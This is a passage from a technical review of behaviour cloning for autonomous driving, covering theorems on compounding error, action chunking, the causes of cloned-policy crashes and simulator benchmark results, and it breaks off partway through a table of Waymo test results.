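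The Goldilocks bound follows from the recoverability bound. If no situation is more than $C$ times as common for the policy as for the demonstrator, the policy's error rate in its own situations is at most $C\varepsilon$. With $u = 1$ and the usual error rate and horizon, a ratio of 10 gives a bound of 1, while the quadratic bound is 10. The advantage disappears once $Cu$ reaches $T$, so a finite ratio is not much use if it is very large or if the situations involved are hard to recover from.

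The remedy for this regime uses a simulator to find which situations the policy tends to reach, then gives more weight to the demonstrator's examples from those situations. Spencer and colleagues prove that this makes error grow linearly again if the estimate of the density ratio is accurate. Their experiments could not show whether the remedy helps in practice, because plain cloning already did so well. On seven standard control tasks, such as balancing a pole or making a simulated robot walk, cloning from 25 demonstrations nearly always performed within the demonstrator's margin of error. They conclude that these tasks all belong to the easy regime and are poor tests of compounding error.

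Spencer and colleagues speculate that the Goldilocks regime is common in the real world. This seems right for small deviations within a lane, since people drift slightly all the time and correct themselves. People also get into near-crashes, so in principle the density ratio for those is finite too. But the analysis assumes unlimited data. At the SHRP 2 rate, the largest public dataset, which covers about 51,000 miles, would contain about four near-crashes. For a policy trained on that dataset, the ratio for many dangerous situations is effectively infinite, because there are no examples to reweight. Latching can also put a car in situations that people almost never enter, such as standing still in a clear lane with a green light ahead.

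If the policy can't match the demonstrator, the demonstrator's situations may not be the best ones to learn from. *Efficient Imitation Under Misspecification* (2025) studies methods that infer a goal from demonstrations and then improve the policy by trial and error around selected situations. It proves that a learner that can't match the demonstrator benefits from also practising in situations that good policies within its abilities would reach. For example, a skilled driver might pass through a narrow gap at speed, while a less precise policy would do better to learn to slow down and wait.

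## When is the growth of errors mild, and when is it exponential?

The quadratic bound is a worst case, and two later theorems seem to disagree about how errors grow. One shows that a cloned policy's losses need not grow with the length of the drive, while the other shows that errors can grow exponentially, even in a system where disturbances fade by themselves.

### A bound without the horizon

Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, study policies that output probabilities and learn with the logarithmic loss. If the policy gave the demonstrator's action a probability $p$, that step adds $\log(1/p)$ to the loss, which is 0 when $p$ is 1 and about 2.3 when $p$ is 0.1. Their main result needs three conditions:

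- Training selects from a set of candidate policies, $\Pi$, and one of the candidates behaves exactly as the demonstrator does.
- The total reward for a run lies between 0 and some limit $R$. If a drive earns 1 for ending without a crash and 0 otherwise, $R$ is 1 however long the drive is.
- The policy uses the same parameters at every step, as nearly all cloned policies do. A longer drive then doesn't require a larger set of candidates.

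Suppose also that the demonstrator always acts the same way in the same situation. With $n$ recorded runs, the following holds with probability at least $1-\delta$:

$$J(\pi^*) - J(\hat{\pi}) \;\le\; 8R\,\frac{\log(2|\Pi|/\delta)}{n}$$

Here $J$ is expected reward instead of cost, so the left side is how much less reward the clone earns than the demonstrator. $|\Pi|$ is the number of candidates. The bound depends on the horizon $H$ only through $R$. For example, when every step earns its own reward, the bound grows in proportion to $H$.

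The proof compares whole drives instead of single steps. Let $\rho$ be the chance that the policy and the demonstrator disagree at least once during a drive.

1. A drive without any disagreement earns the same reward as the demonstrator's, and a drive with one loses at most $R$. The expected loss is therefore at most $R\rho$.
2. The value of $\rho$ is the same whichever of them is driving, because both take the car through the same situations until they first disagree. Recordings of the demonstrator can therefore be used to estimate a quantity that matters in closed loop.
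3. Minimising the logarithmic loss selects the candidate under which the recorded drives, taken whole, are most probable. Standard statistical results then limit $\rho$ to $8\log(2|\Pi|/\delta)/n$.

This is consistent with the quadratic bound. An average error rate of 0.001 over drives of 100 steps could mean that 10 per cent of drives contain one mistake each, or that 0.1 per cent contain a mistake at every step. The older analysis limits only the average, so it has to multiply by the number of steps to allow for the first possibility. Foster and colleagues limit the share of drives that contain any mistake. One mistake can still ruin the rest of a drive, but such drives become rarer as recordings accumulate, at a rate that doesn't depend on how long the drives are.

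Foster and colleagues also prove that, under these conditions, no method that questions the demonstrator during training, as DAgger does, can improve on the bound for every set of candidates. This holds even when mistakes are easy to recover from. They still expect such methods to help in practice, for other reasons. In one of their examples, the demonstrator's first action is very hard to predict, but the correction for getting it wrong is easy to learn. DAgger can learn that correction, so it doesn't have to master the first action as a clone does.

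Foster and colleagues lengthened several tasks while keeping the expert's total reward fixed. Between 50 and 500 steps, the clone of a simulated walking figure fell no further behind its expert, and in the Atari game Beamrider the gap narrowed slightly. In a toy version of driving, where a car moves forward one square per step and changes lane to avoid obstacles, the clone did slightly worse on longer runs. It did clearly worse on longer runs of a task that required closing a sequence of brackets in the right order. They attribute both declines to the more complicated policies that longer versions of these tasks require, which in effect raise $\log|\Pi|$. A rough measure of the expert network's complexity did rise with the horizon, steeply for the brackets and mildly for the car.

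In every task, the expert was a neural network and the clone had the same architecture, so the first condition held by design. That condition is much less certain to hold when the demonstrator is human, because a person may react to a siren that the recordings leave out.

### Exponential growth in a stable system

*The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* (Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie, 2025) covers actions that can take any value in a range, such as a steering angle. In the paper, a system is stable if the effect of a small push shrinks exponentially over time. In the main theorem, the system is stable both when left alone and when the demonstrator controls it.

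Even so, they construct stable systems in which a clone can match the demonstrator's recorded actions to within a small average error $\varepsilon$ and still have a closed-loop error over $H$ steps that is at least proportional to $1.05^H\varepsilon$, up to a ceiling. Over 100 steps, $1.05^H$ is about 130, and over 200 steps, about 17,000. The 1.05 comes from the construction and is not an estimate for any vehicle.

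The theorem covers every learning method that uses only demonstrations, provided the resulting policy is "simple". A simple policy responds only to the current state, and its average action changes smoothly with the state. It may add random noise, but the noise can't depend on the state.

The proof uses two systems that look the same in the recordings:

1. The learner faces one of two systems and doesn't know which. In both, the state includes an offset, which could be thought of as a sideways displacement.
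2. Each system has its own demonstrator, who would remove any offset in one step. The correction that works in one system makes the offset larger in the other.
3. In the relevant recordings the offset is always zero, so they contain no corrections, and the two systems produce identical data.
4. The policy must still respond somehow to an offset. Because it is smooth, its response to a small offset is roughly proportional to the offset, with some multiplier $a$.
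5. Another part of the task is hard to learn exactly. A small error there creates an offset, and in at least one of the two systems the policy's response then makes it grow at every step.

With one choice of the construction's settings, the first system multiplies the offset by $1.5 + a$ at each step and the second multiplies it by $a - 0.875$. An offset shrinks only if its multiplier is between −1 and 1. So $a$ must be between −2.5 and −0.5 in the first system and between −0.125 and 1.875 in the second, and no value works in both. The best compromise, $a = -0.3125$, gives a multiplier with an absolute value of about 1.19 in both systems. An offset of one millimetre then grows to about three centimetres in 20 steps.

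Both systems are stable when left alone, so doing nothing would be safe. But the policy also has to copy the recorded actions, and in the first system those actions cancel the effect that would otherwise make the offset fade.

Simchowitz and colleagues trained policies on a system of this kind. During ordinary cloning, the error on held-out recordings fell while the error in closed loop rose. Random actions eventually led to smaller errors than any of the learned policies. The system damped the effects of random actions, but the learned policies kept compounding their own mistakes.

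#### What avoids exponential growth

Policies that are not simple can escape this construction. If the only unknown is which of two opposite corrections works, a policy can alternate between them. The wrong one enlarges the offset once, and the right one then removes it. A policy with memory can identify which system it is in from how the offset responded to its last action. A policy can also switch abruptly between corrections as the offset's size changes. Simchowitz and colleagues show that these strategies work in simplified cases but leave open when they work more generally.

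Knowing how the system responds to each action would also help, because engineers could then rule out every policy that would make it unstable.

Better demonstrations can also prevent exponential growth. If the recorded states spread in every direction around the usual path, the recordings show how the demonstrator responds to deviations from that path. Simchowitz and colleagues prove that ordinary cloning then keeps the growth of errors roughly proportional to the horizon, if the policies are smooth and the demonstrator keeps the system stable.

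None of the changes to the policy is enough if the system may be unstable when left alone. Simchowitz and colleagues prove that, for such systems, the error of any method that learns only from the demonstrator's recordings can grow exponentially, whatever kind of policy it produces. Their lower bound on the error doubles with each step, rising about a thousandfold in ten steps, until it reaches a ceiling. The bound is for the hardest systems in a family, so it doesn't imply that imitation is this hard in every unstable system. The proof also needs more state variables as the horizon gets longer.

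### Two measures of closeness

The theorems are compatible because they use different measures of closeness to the demonstrator. Foster and colleagues' proof depends on how often the learner's action is exactly the same as the demonstrator's, while Simchowitz and colleagues measure how far apart the two actions are.

If the demonstrator steers at 0.1200 and the policy at 0.1201, their actions disagree, even though the difference is tiny. If this happens at least once in every drive, $\rho$ is 1 and the bound of Foster and colleagues only limits the expected loss to $R$, which was already known. Simchowitz and colleagues show that such disagreements are normal for continuous actions. From $n$ exact examples of a smooth function, a learner can get within about $1/n$ of the right value on average and still almost never match it exactly. The bound remains true, but its first condition is unrealistic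 for precise steering.

Their walking figure had continuous actions, yet its errors did not grow with the horizon. Continuous actions can lead to exponential error growth, but they don't always.

Engineers can also divide the steering range into bins and train the policy to pick one. The policy can then match the demonstrated choice exactly, but binning introduces a rounding error, which Simchowitz and colleagues warn can grow exponentially. Cao and Xie (2026) show in *Understanding Behavior Cloning with Action Quantization* that the effect of rounding grows only polynomially with the horizon if the system is stable and the policy meets a probabilistic version of smoothness.

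### Steering, braking and skids

These theorems concern abstract systems, so deciding which one fits a car takes some judgement. Pulling out of a junction, changing lanes and stopping for a pedestrian are close to yes-or-no decisions, so it makes sense to count exact matches for them, but fine control of the wheel and brake is continuous.

When nobody steers a car on a dry road, a sideways drift doesn't fade by itself, so the car is not stable in the strict sense. But the offset grows in proportion to time, which is far slower than exponential growth, and an attentive driver corrects it. Drivers also wander slightly within their lanes, so recordings contain some of the variation that makes cloning safer. Engineers also know fairly well how a car responds to its controls on a dry surface. Together, these facts make exponential growth of errors unlikely in routine lane-keeping.

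Gentle braking is similar. If a policy brakes a little too lightly behind another car, the gap closes steadily and the policy usually has time to correct. Close to another vehicle, though, an error can be serious without growing. Simchowitz and colleagues use penalties that rise gradually with the size of the error, but a few centimetres can separate a near-crash from a crash.

A skid is closer to the unstable case. When the rear tyres lose grip, a small rotation can produce further rotation unless the driver quickly steers against it. The right correction depends on the surface, but a wet road and an icy one may look alike on camera, and gentle driving may produce nearly identical recordings on both, much like the two systems in the proof.

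The theorem for unstable systems assumes a demonstrator who can keep control, but many drivers cannot do this in a skid. Electronic stability control should help a cloned policy as well as a person, because it makes the car more stable. A skid lasts only a few seconds and involves few variables, so it may be easier to handle than the systems in the proof.

### Committing to several actions at once

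Many robot policies use action chunking. They predict a sequence of actions from one observation and carry out several before making another observation. Zhang, Pfrommer and colleagues (2025) prove in *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning* that this can remove exponential growth. During a chunk, the policy can't make its mistakes worse by reacting to them, and a stable system damps them before the next observation. With long enough chunks, the closed-loop error stays within a constant factor of the error on recordings, regardless of the horizon.

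Predicting a chunk of several actions at once helps only if the policy carries out the chunk before predicting again. In a simulated task where a robot arm hangs up a tool, policies that predicted many actions but carried out only one before predicting again succeeded much less often than those that carried out several. Quirks of human behaviour can't explain the gain, because the demonstrator was a trained network that responded only to the current state.

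The system must also be stable when left alone. Chunking made performance far worse in a simulated running task that lacked this stability. For such unstable systems, Zhang and colleagues add noise to the demonstrator's actions while recording the demonstrations.

In *Why Does Action Chunking Improve Behavioral Cloning Performance in Robotic Control?*, Lazzati, Stachowicz and colleagues (2026) question whether chunking helps because it commits the policy to a sequence of actions. They tested "delayed" policies, which choose a new action at every step but base it on an observation from several steps earlier, and policies that choose the delay at random at each step. The table gives success rates in simulated robot tasks, using the best chunk length or delay for each.

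| Task | One action at a time | Chunking | Fixed delay | Random delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Libero-90 (90 household tasks) | 68.9% | 89.2% | 94.0% | 93.6% |
| Square | 69.0% | 85.4% | 80.8% | 82.4% |
| Transport | 3.3% | 12.6% | 7.9% | 12.1% |
| Tool Hang | 28.0% | 75.2% | 51.6% | 71.8% |

A fixed delay was enough on Libero-90, but not on the other three tasks and generally not on a real robot arm. Random delays came close to chunking in simulation and matched or beat it on the real arm. Lazzati and colleagues suggest that a chunking policy works partly like a group of policies with different delays, whose errors tend to cancel out.

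They give two other reasons why old observations help. People pause and react late, so their actions can depend more on what they saw a moment ago than on the current view. In the Libero recordings, the best predictor of an action was the observation from ten steps earlier, which is about half a second. The policy's own mistakes have also had less time to affect older observations.

For smooth systems, Lazzati and colleagues prove the same upper bound on compounding error for chunks and for delays of $k$ steps. Over $H$ steps, the bound is proportional to $(k+1)^{H/k}\varepsilon$. When $H = 100$, the multiplier is about 26 billion for $k = 10$ and 2,601 for $k = 50$, compared with $2^{100}$, or about $1.3 \times 10^{30}$, for a policy that acts one step at a time. Robots that use chunks of about ten steps perform well, so these bounds are far too pessimistic for typical tasks. They still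 show that a delay can limit compounding error as much as a chunk can in the worst case.

The stability that Zhang and colleagues require may also be uncommon in practice. *Measuring the Stability Assumption Behind Action Chunking* (2026) reports experiments that introduced an error into chunking policies at individual states and tracked whether it grew or shrank. The error clearly shrank at few states. Letting the policy observe again sooner often stopped an error from growing but rarely made it shrink, which suggests that ordinary cloning doesn't reliably teach a policy to recover.

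*Goal-Oriented Reactive Simulation for Closed-Loop Trajectory Prediction* (2026) uses six-second simulated drives to compare a model trained only on recordings with one trained in closed loop. The closed-loop model had 27.0 per cent fewer collisions when both models updated their plans every second, and 21.5 per cent fewer when they updated every half-second. Its advantage was smaller when updates were less frequent. This fits the idea that frequent feedback helps most when a policy has learned to use it.

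Acting on old observations can keep a car steady in routine driving, but it could make an emergency worse. In the earlier car-following example, the second driver had 1.2 seconds to start braking. If a policy has just begun a one-second chunk when the lead car brakes, it can't respond until the chunk ends, which leaves 0.2 seconds. A policy with a one-second delay always responds that late. Both are like a driver who looked away at the wrong moment.

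### How many miles would a guarantee about crashes need?

The calculation here extends the bound of Foster and colleagues, who do not apply it to crashes. Suppose each demonstration is an independent mile of driving that earns a reward of 1 if it ends without a crash and 0 if it doesn't. Then $R$ is 1, and the reward the clone loses is its extra chance of crashing per mile.

Without its constants, the bound is $\log|\Pi|/n$. Average US drivers have about 1.9 reportable crashes per million miles. For the bound to keep the clone's extra crashes below that rate, so that it crashes at most about twice as often as an average driver, the number of recorded miles must satisfy:

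$$n \;>\; \frac{\log|\Pi|}{1.9\times10^{-6}} \;\approx\; 530{,}000\,\log|\Pi|$$

With the constants included, the required number of miles is about 4.2 million times $\log(2|\Pi|/\delta)$. Limiting the extra crashes to a tenth of the average rate takes ten times as many miles.

Even with only two candidate policies, a guarantee with 95 per cent confidence would need about 18 million miles. A real network can represent far more policies. With a million parameters stored in 16 bits each, $\log|\Pi|$ is about 11 million, and the simpler formula requires about six trillion miles, which Tesla's manually driven US fleet would take almost 200 years to drive. Counting parameters this way greatly exaggerates how much data networks need in practice, and a policy can be safe without a proof. The figure mainly shows that the theorem can't certify a low crash rate for a network of ordinary size.

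Removing the horizon from the bound is still a large improvement. A car that travels at 30 mph and makes 20 decisions a second takes 2,400 steps per mile, so the older analysis would require about 1.3 billion times $\log|\Pi|$ miles.

Human drivers don't always act the same way in the same situation. When demonstrators vary like this, the error generally falls only as $1/\sqrt{n}$, which alone would raise the requirement to about 280 billion times $\log|\Pi|$. But Foster and colleagues' bound for this case is smaller when the demonstrator's total reward varies little between runs. Crashes are so rare that the variance of this reward is only about 1.9 in a million, which brings the requirement back to roughly 530,000 times $\log|\Pi|$, ignoring constants and a factor that grows slowly with $n$.

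The factor of 530,000 comes from the rarity of crashes. Suppose two candidate policies behave identically except in one situation that arises on average once every 530,000 miles, where one brakes and the other crashes. No loss function can distinguish them until the recordings include that situation, and about 1.6 million miles of driving must be recorded for a 95 per cent chance of including it. A policy could therefore have twice the crash rate of the people it learned from even if its errors hardly grow during a drive.

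## Do crash situations come from drift, missing examples or bad examples?

A crash alone doesn't show that compounding error was the cause, because a cloned policy can fail in three ways:

- Drift: the policy's own errors take the car into a situation that no demonstrator was in.
- Missing examples: traffic, weather or the road produces a rare situation that any driver could meet but few recordings contain.
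- Bad examples: the recordings contain the situation, but the demonstrators responded poorly.

The textbook *An Introduction to Deep Reinforcement and Imitation Learning* (2025) groups drift, missing examples and bad examples under covariate shift. *Artificial Intelligence for Modeling and Simulation of Mixed Automated and Human Traffic* (Rahmani, Rasouli and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes between situations that are unfamiliar because the drive started differently and those the policy brought about itself.

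Covariate shift is a misleading name for some of these failures. If the policy meets a rare hazard as often as the demonstrators did, the mix of situations hasn't shifted, and the hazard is missing from the training data only because the recordings are too short. If the demonstrators handled a situation badly, the policy may have seen it many times in training. Keeping the policy close to the demonstrators' usual situations solves neither problem.

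### How to tell the failures apart

Engineers can test for drift by replaying the crash in a simulator, starting the car where a demonstrator would have been. If the policy now avoids the crash, drift was responsible. A policy that drifts slowly may drift again, so engineers can instead return the car to the demonstrator's position at every step and compare the policy's action with the demonstrator's. A policy that fails only through drift will do well in this open-loop test. Such failures occur in modern networks as well as small early ones. *From Imitation to Optimization* (2025) demonstrates them in a policy trained on Waymo's driving data and built on a Transformer, the type of network behind current language models.

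If the policy still crashes when it starts from the demonstrator's position, engineers can search the recordings for similar situations. If they find hardly any, that suggests missing examples, and adding good demonstrations of that situation should help. If they find plenty, and the demonstrators acted much as the policy did, the examples are bad. More recordings of the same drivers won't help, but replacing the recorded actions with better ones should. If the examples are plentiful and good, the fault is probably in the network or its training.

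Kumar, Hong and colleagues (2022), in *When Should We Prefer Offline Reinforcement Learning Over Behavioral Cloning?*, prove a bound that partly separates these failures. In their setting, a run earns a total reward of at most 1, and the clone acts at random in any situation missing from its data. Ignoring constants and logarithmic factors, the clone falls short of the best possible policy by at most:

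$$\frac{(C-1)H}{2} + \frac{|S|H}{N}$$

Here $H$ is the effective horizon, $|S|$ is the number of possible situations and $N$ is the amount of data. $C$ is 1 if the recordings come from the best possible policy, and larger if they underrepresent what that policy would do. Ten times as much data cuts the term containing $N$ to a tenth but leaves the term containing $C$ unchanged, so more data alone can't correct for bad examples.

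This does not fully separate the three causes. The term containing $N$ covers both drift and missing examples, because the proof counts every visit to an unrecorded situation. $C$ can also exceed 1 just because drives start from different places in use than in the recordings.

The practical tests involve some judgement too. Different demonstrators would have been in different places, and engineers have to decide which recorded situations count as similar. The result can also change if the replay starts ten seconds before the crash instead of one.

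### Which failure does each type of crash resemble?

The matches in the table are inferences from how human crashes unfold, not experimental results.

| Crash situation | Replay from a demonstrator's position | Likeliest failure | Main doubt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vehicle ahead brakes suddenly | Crash probably remains | Missing and bad examples | The policy may have drifted too close |
| Gradual road departure | Crash probably disappears | Drift | The policy may have copied a high speed |
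| Misjudged gap at a junction | Crash probably remains | Missing examples | Demonstrators may accept gaps that are too short |
| Overcorrection in a skid | Depends on when the replay starts | All three combined | What caused the skid |
| Drowsiness | Not applicable, as networks don't get drowsy | Bad examples | How often drowsiness changed the recorded action |

Even a policy that has positioned the car well has to respond when the vehicle ahead brakes hard. Ordinary recordings mostly show gentle braking, and recordings of emergencies often show a late response, so missing examples and bad examples are both likely problems. Drift can still turn a manageable event into a crash by leaving much less time to brake, for example if the policy has gradually closed to 0.8 seconds behind a vehicle that its demonstrators would have followed at 1.5 seconds.

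Gradual road departure most closely matches compounding error, because the recordings contain few corrections from near the edge of the lane. Human drivers usually leave the road for other reasons, such as distraction, so a human's departure can look like a policy's but have a different cause. On a bend, speed may matter more than steering. Speeding is common in ordinary driving, so a policy that enters too fast may be copying its demonstrators accurately.

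Drift has little to do with a misjudged gap, because a car waiting at a junction is in a position where a demonstrator's car would also have been. Large sets of recordings contain thousands of gaps that drivers took or refused, but far fewer in which the approaching car was travelling much faster than usual, which is when a misjudgement is most dangerous. Some recorded gaps may also be bad examples that look good, such as when a demonstrator pulls out too soon but the turn ends safely because the other driver brakes to make room.

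A skid can involve missing examples, bad examples and drift. Skids are rare in recordings, some drivers who skid steer too far, and the policy's own steering errors can quickly make the skid worse. If the policy took an icy bend faster than its demonstrators would have, a replay that starts before the bend at the demonstrators' speed may prevent the crash, which would point to drift. A replay that starts after the tyres have lost grip probably won't prevent it.

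A network doesn't get drowsy, but it can learn from the small share of ordinary driving in which drivers were. Most of the recorded actions in those moments were probably normal, so the harm should be small, and engineers can remove such clips if a camera recorded the driver's face. Removing them could also remove rare examples of recovery, such as a sleepy driver wandering towards the lane line and steering back. When the network has to respond to another driver who has fallen asleep and crossed the centre line, missing examples are the more likely problem.

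### Why the average error hides these failures

Kumar and colleagues call a situation critical if only a few of the possible actions are nearly as good as the best one. A robot crossing open ground can take many routes to its goal, but in a narrow doorway it has to steer precisely. Most ordinary driving is like crossing open ground, in that many actions are about equally good, but in the last seconds before a crash only a few are.

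Suppose critical moments make up 1 in 100,000 frames. A policy makes the wrong choice in 1 in 1,000 ordinary frames and in every critical frame. Its average error is:

$$0.99999 \times 0.001 + 0.00001 \times 1 \approx 0.00101$$

If the policy handled critical moments as well as ordinary ones, its average error would be 0.00100. Failing in every critical moment therefore adds only 0.00001. In a test on a million held-out frames, that means about 1,010 errors instead of 1,000, but the total typically varies by about 32 through chance. The test would need about 40 million frames, or 556 hours of driving at 20 frames a second, for the difference to reach twice the chance variation. Even that is an underestimate, because neighbouring frames are not independent.

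If each emergency lasts five seconds, one occurs every 10 million frames, or about every 4,200 miles at 30 mph. That is between the near-crash rates in the 100-Car and SHRP 2 studies. If the policy crashed every time, its crash rate on the road would be about 130 times the average rate of reported crashes for US drivers.

Engineers can easily find this failure by scoring critical frames separately, provided they can identify them. They can't find drift this way, because all the held-out frames come from positions the demonstrators reached. With bad examples, the score can be misleading even on critical frames. If the drivers in the held-out recordings braked late, a policy that brakes in good time has a larger error than one that copies them.

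### Corrections close to a crash

In DAgger, the demonstrator provides the right actions for situations the policy gets into, which mainly helps with drift. It does less for missing examples, because a rare hazard doesn't become more common when the policy drives. It may help with some bad examples, since a person who labels a recording afterwards is paying attention and has time to think.

DAgger's guarantee also depends on whether the demonstrator can recover from a mistake. Spencer and colleagues illustrate this with three toy systems in which one situation has no penalty and every other situation has a penalty of 1 per step. If the demonstrator can return to the good situation in one step, the extra penalty under DAgger grows as $T\varepsilon$. If returning takes $k$ steps, it grows as $kT\varepsilon$. If returning is impossible, the extra penalty under any method can grow as $T^2\varepsilon$,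 the same as under plain cloning.

For a one-minute drive of 1,200 steps and an error rate of 0.001, the bound is 1.2 if the car recovers from an error in one step and 24 if recovery takes one second. If the car cannot recover, the bound is too loose to guarantee anything.

A car can easily be past the point of recovery one second before impact. Suppose it is travelling at 20 m/s (45 mph) with a stationary vehicle 20 metres ahead. Braking at 6 m/s², it needs 33 metres to stop, so a demonstrator who takes over now and brakes in a straight line will still hit the vehicle at about 13 m/s. Braking is still worth teaching because it cuts the car's kinetic energy by 60 per cent before impact. Swerving might prevent the crash if there is a clear lane.

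Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) allow for this limit in a safety test proposed in *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part I*. When another vehicle cuts in, they calculate the smallest deceleration that would avoid a collision, and they exclude cases where a collision is unavoidable. They also propose testing whether an automated car avoids dangerous positions, for example by not lingering in another vehicle's blind spot.

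The same idea is a strong argument against the pessimism about late corrections. If the policy starts following too closely, a demonstrator can correct it while the error is still easy to reverse. The policy then has more time to react when the vehicle ahead brakes, just as long headways protected SHRP 2 drivers who looked away. Liu and Feng also suggest reducing the number of dangerous situations, possibly through defensive driving, as one response to the shortage of rare examples. Ordinary recordings contain plenty of sensible speeds and gaps, so caution before danger arises is probably what imitation can teach best.

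Earlier corrections still have limits. Some hazards give little warning, such as a child running out from behind a parked van. Demonstrators also correct only what they consider wrong, so if they usually follow 1.2 seconds behind the car in front, they will probably accept the same gap from the policy. Liu and colleagues add that too much caution can be dangerous, since braking earlier or harder than other drivers expect may cause a rear-end collision.

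### The ceiling set by the demonstrators

A policy that takes each action exactly as often as its demonstrators do in every situation will have about the same crash rate. A perfect clone of average US drivers would therefore have about 1.9 reported crashes per million miles. This assumes that the policy can observe whatever influenced the drivers. If it can't observe their attention, it may reproduce their lapses at different times or for different durations, and its crash rate could be higher or lower than theirs.

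*Transcendence* (Zhang, Zhu and colleagues, 2024) proves a related result for a model that learns from several experts. If the experts contribute equally and the model exactly reproduces the mixture of their choices, its expected reward is the average of theirs, so it can't beat the best of them. The proof concerns single decisions, but over a whole drive, a clone that follows as closely as one driver and brakes as gently as another could do worse than either.

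A network trained only to imitate human drivers may crash more often than they do. In *Learning naturalistic driving environment with statistical realism* (2023), Yan, Zou and colleagues trained a network on traffic at a busy Michigan roundabout. They report that such a network matches normal driving but can produce unrealistically high crash rates, because its training data contain so few dangerous moments. They added a component that corrects dangerous actions and another that lets some conflicts through. The full model had 1.25 crashes per 10,000 km, compared with 1.21 in real traffic. But they had adjusted the share of conflicts let through to fit the crash statistics, so this match doesn't show that imitation alone reaches the human rate.

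*Behavioural Quality Is Not Learning Utility* (2026) reports a similar problem in simulated motorway traffic, where data-driven models crashed and left the road substantially more often than rule-based ones. Both studies modelled surrounding traffic, so the size of the shortfall may not apply to a company's system built for road use.

#### Choosing better drivers

Recording safer drivers can raise the level of safety that a system can learn by imitation, but crash records are a poor way to find those drivers. A driver who covers 12,000 miles a year at the average crash rate has a 93 per cent chance of going three years without a reported crash, compared with 97 per cent for a driver with half that risk. Selecting people with clean records therefore changes the group very little. Speeding, short headways and phone use are much more frequent than crashes, so they are probably more useful for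 selection.

Safer drivers also get into fewer emergencies, so riskier drivers may supply a disproportionate share of the emergency examples in a mixed dataset. *A Taxonomy of Transcendence* (Abreu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) shows that a model can outperform all of its sources in the opposite case, where the people who know a subject best supply more of the examples, as lawyers might for questions of law.

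#### Averaging out mistakes

A model can also outperform the people it imitates by always choosing the most probable action, which works like a majority vote among them. Zhang and colleagues tested this by training networks to predict chess players' moves. Networks trained on games by players rated up to 1,000 or 1,300 reached a rating of about 1,500 when they nearly always chose the most probable move. The improvement came mainly from large gains in a few positions. This is encouraging for driving, where a few moments also decide the outcome.

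A network trained on chess players rated up to 1,500 did not surpass them. Zhang and colleagues suggest that a 1,000-rated player resembles a 1,500-rated player who makes random mistakes, but that a 1,500-rated player doesn't resemble a 2,000-rated player who makes random mistakes. Abreu and colleagues trained a model on 100 simulated experts who each knew only 20 per cent of a set of facts, and it answered over 80 per cent correctly. However, they had made the experts' errors independent, and they warn that real non-experts often share misconceptions.

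Drivers' lapses of attention are closer to random mistakes than speeding or following too closely, so a majority vote would probably prevent a larger share of the crashes caused by lapses than of those caused by the other two.

#### Better sensors

An automated car may have radar, and cameras that cover every side at once. These sensors can reduce the errors that a cloned policy adds to those of the drivers it copies, but cloning alone doesn't teach the policy to use information the drivers lacked. Suppose a roof-mounted sensor detects a child behind a parked van, while the driver sees only the van and holds the same speed. The training example then pairs a detected child with holding speed.

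Problems also arise when the recording leaves out something the driver could see. Etesami and Geiger (2020), in *Causal Transfer for Imitation Learning and Decision Making under Sensor-shift*, use the example of drone videos of motorway traffic, which don't show indicator lights. In their simplified case, a driver slows down when the car ahead signals, and that car then changes lane. With the signal missing from the data, it looks as if the car ahead changes lane only when the driver behind slows down. A policy that relied on this pattern could hold its speed, predicting that the other car would then stay in its lane, and crash.

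Etesami and Geiger develop methods that use knowledge of each sensor's characteristics to correct for such differences. For imitation, though, their goal is still to match the demonstrator's behaviour as closely as possible. The policy needs some training signal besides the driver's actions to learn to brake for a child the driver never saw.

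## How do cloned drivers perform in rare and dangerous scenes?

Researchers can't let a cloned policy crash on a public road, so they test it in scenes that are crowded, unusual or hard for another driving system and count its failures. Nearly all of these tests use simulators or recordings, and the main ones don't reconstruct real crashes. Experiments from before 2025 used networks well behind current ones, so their absolute scores don't show how well current networks drive. The experiments are still useful because they varied the training data more systematically than most later work.

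### Traffic, and cars that stay stopped

Codevilla, López and colleagues (2019), in *Exploring the Limitations of Behavior Cloning for Autonomous Driving*, built a test in CARLA called NoCrash. A policy drives the same 25 routes in an empty town, in regular traffic and in dense traffic. It fails a route if it has a collision above a set force or runs out of time. The main policy learned from 10 hours of driving by a program that knew the exact position of every vehicle and pedestrian. The table shows how many routes that policy completed.

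| Conditions | Empty town | Regular traffic | Dense traffic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same town and weather as in training | 97% | 83% | 42% |
| New town and new weather | 90% | 56% | 24% |

In the training town, the policy failed on 3 per cent of routes when the streets were empty and 58 per cent in dense traffic. The routes were the same, so drift within the lane should cause about as many failures with traffic as without it, and therefore explains few of the failures in dense traffic. Bad examples are also unlikely to be the cause, because the researchers designed the demonstrator to avoid collisions. The recordings may have contained too few of these encounters, or the policy may have drifted too close to other vehicles, and NoCrash can't separate these two possibilities.

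More data often didn't help. Codevilla and colleagues compared 2, 10, 50 and 100 hours of demonstrations, and 10 hours gave the best results on most tasks, including dense traffic. All the recordings came from one town with 2.9 km of road. At an assumed average of 20 km/h, 100 hours would cover every stretch about 700 times, so the later hours probably added little new. The policy also reacted better to the car models and colours it had seen most often.

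One type of failure became more common as the training data grew, so missing examples can't easily explain it. The car would stop, for example at a red light, and never move off again. Codevilla and colleagues call this the inertia problem. It arose because the policy had learned to associate low speed with not accelerating. They reduced it by also training the network to predict the car's speed from the camera image, which raised success in dense traffic from 28 to 42 per cent in the training town.

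The random seed used in training also had a large effect. Codevilla and colleagues trained the same network 12 times with different seeds, and its success in dense traffic varied by up to 38 per cent, even when every run started from the same pretrained image network. Of two policies that differed only in their seed, one hit other vehicles more often, while the other stopped for no reason more often. Small differences between systems trained only once are therefore weak evidence that one is better.

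### Waymo's test on difficult scenes

Lu, Fu and colleagues (2022), in *Imitation Is Not Enough*, split over 100,000 miles of human driving in San Francisco into 10-second segments. To measure how difficult each segment was, they trained a network to predict whether one of Waymo's planners would crash or nearly crash if it re-drove the segment in simulation. They trained it on about 86,000 segments labelled by people.

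In each test, the policy takes over at the start of a segment and drives for 10 seconds while the other road users repeat their recorded movements. It fails if it touches anything or leaves the road. The table gives averages over three training runs.

| Method | Training segments | Failures, hardest 1% | Failures, all segments | Distance covered, relative to the human |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Behaviour cloning | All | 9.74% | 4.35% | 99% |
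| Behaviour cloning | Hardest 10% | 5.79% | 3.64% | 98% |
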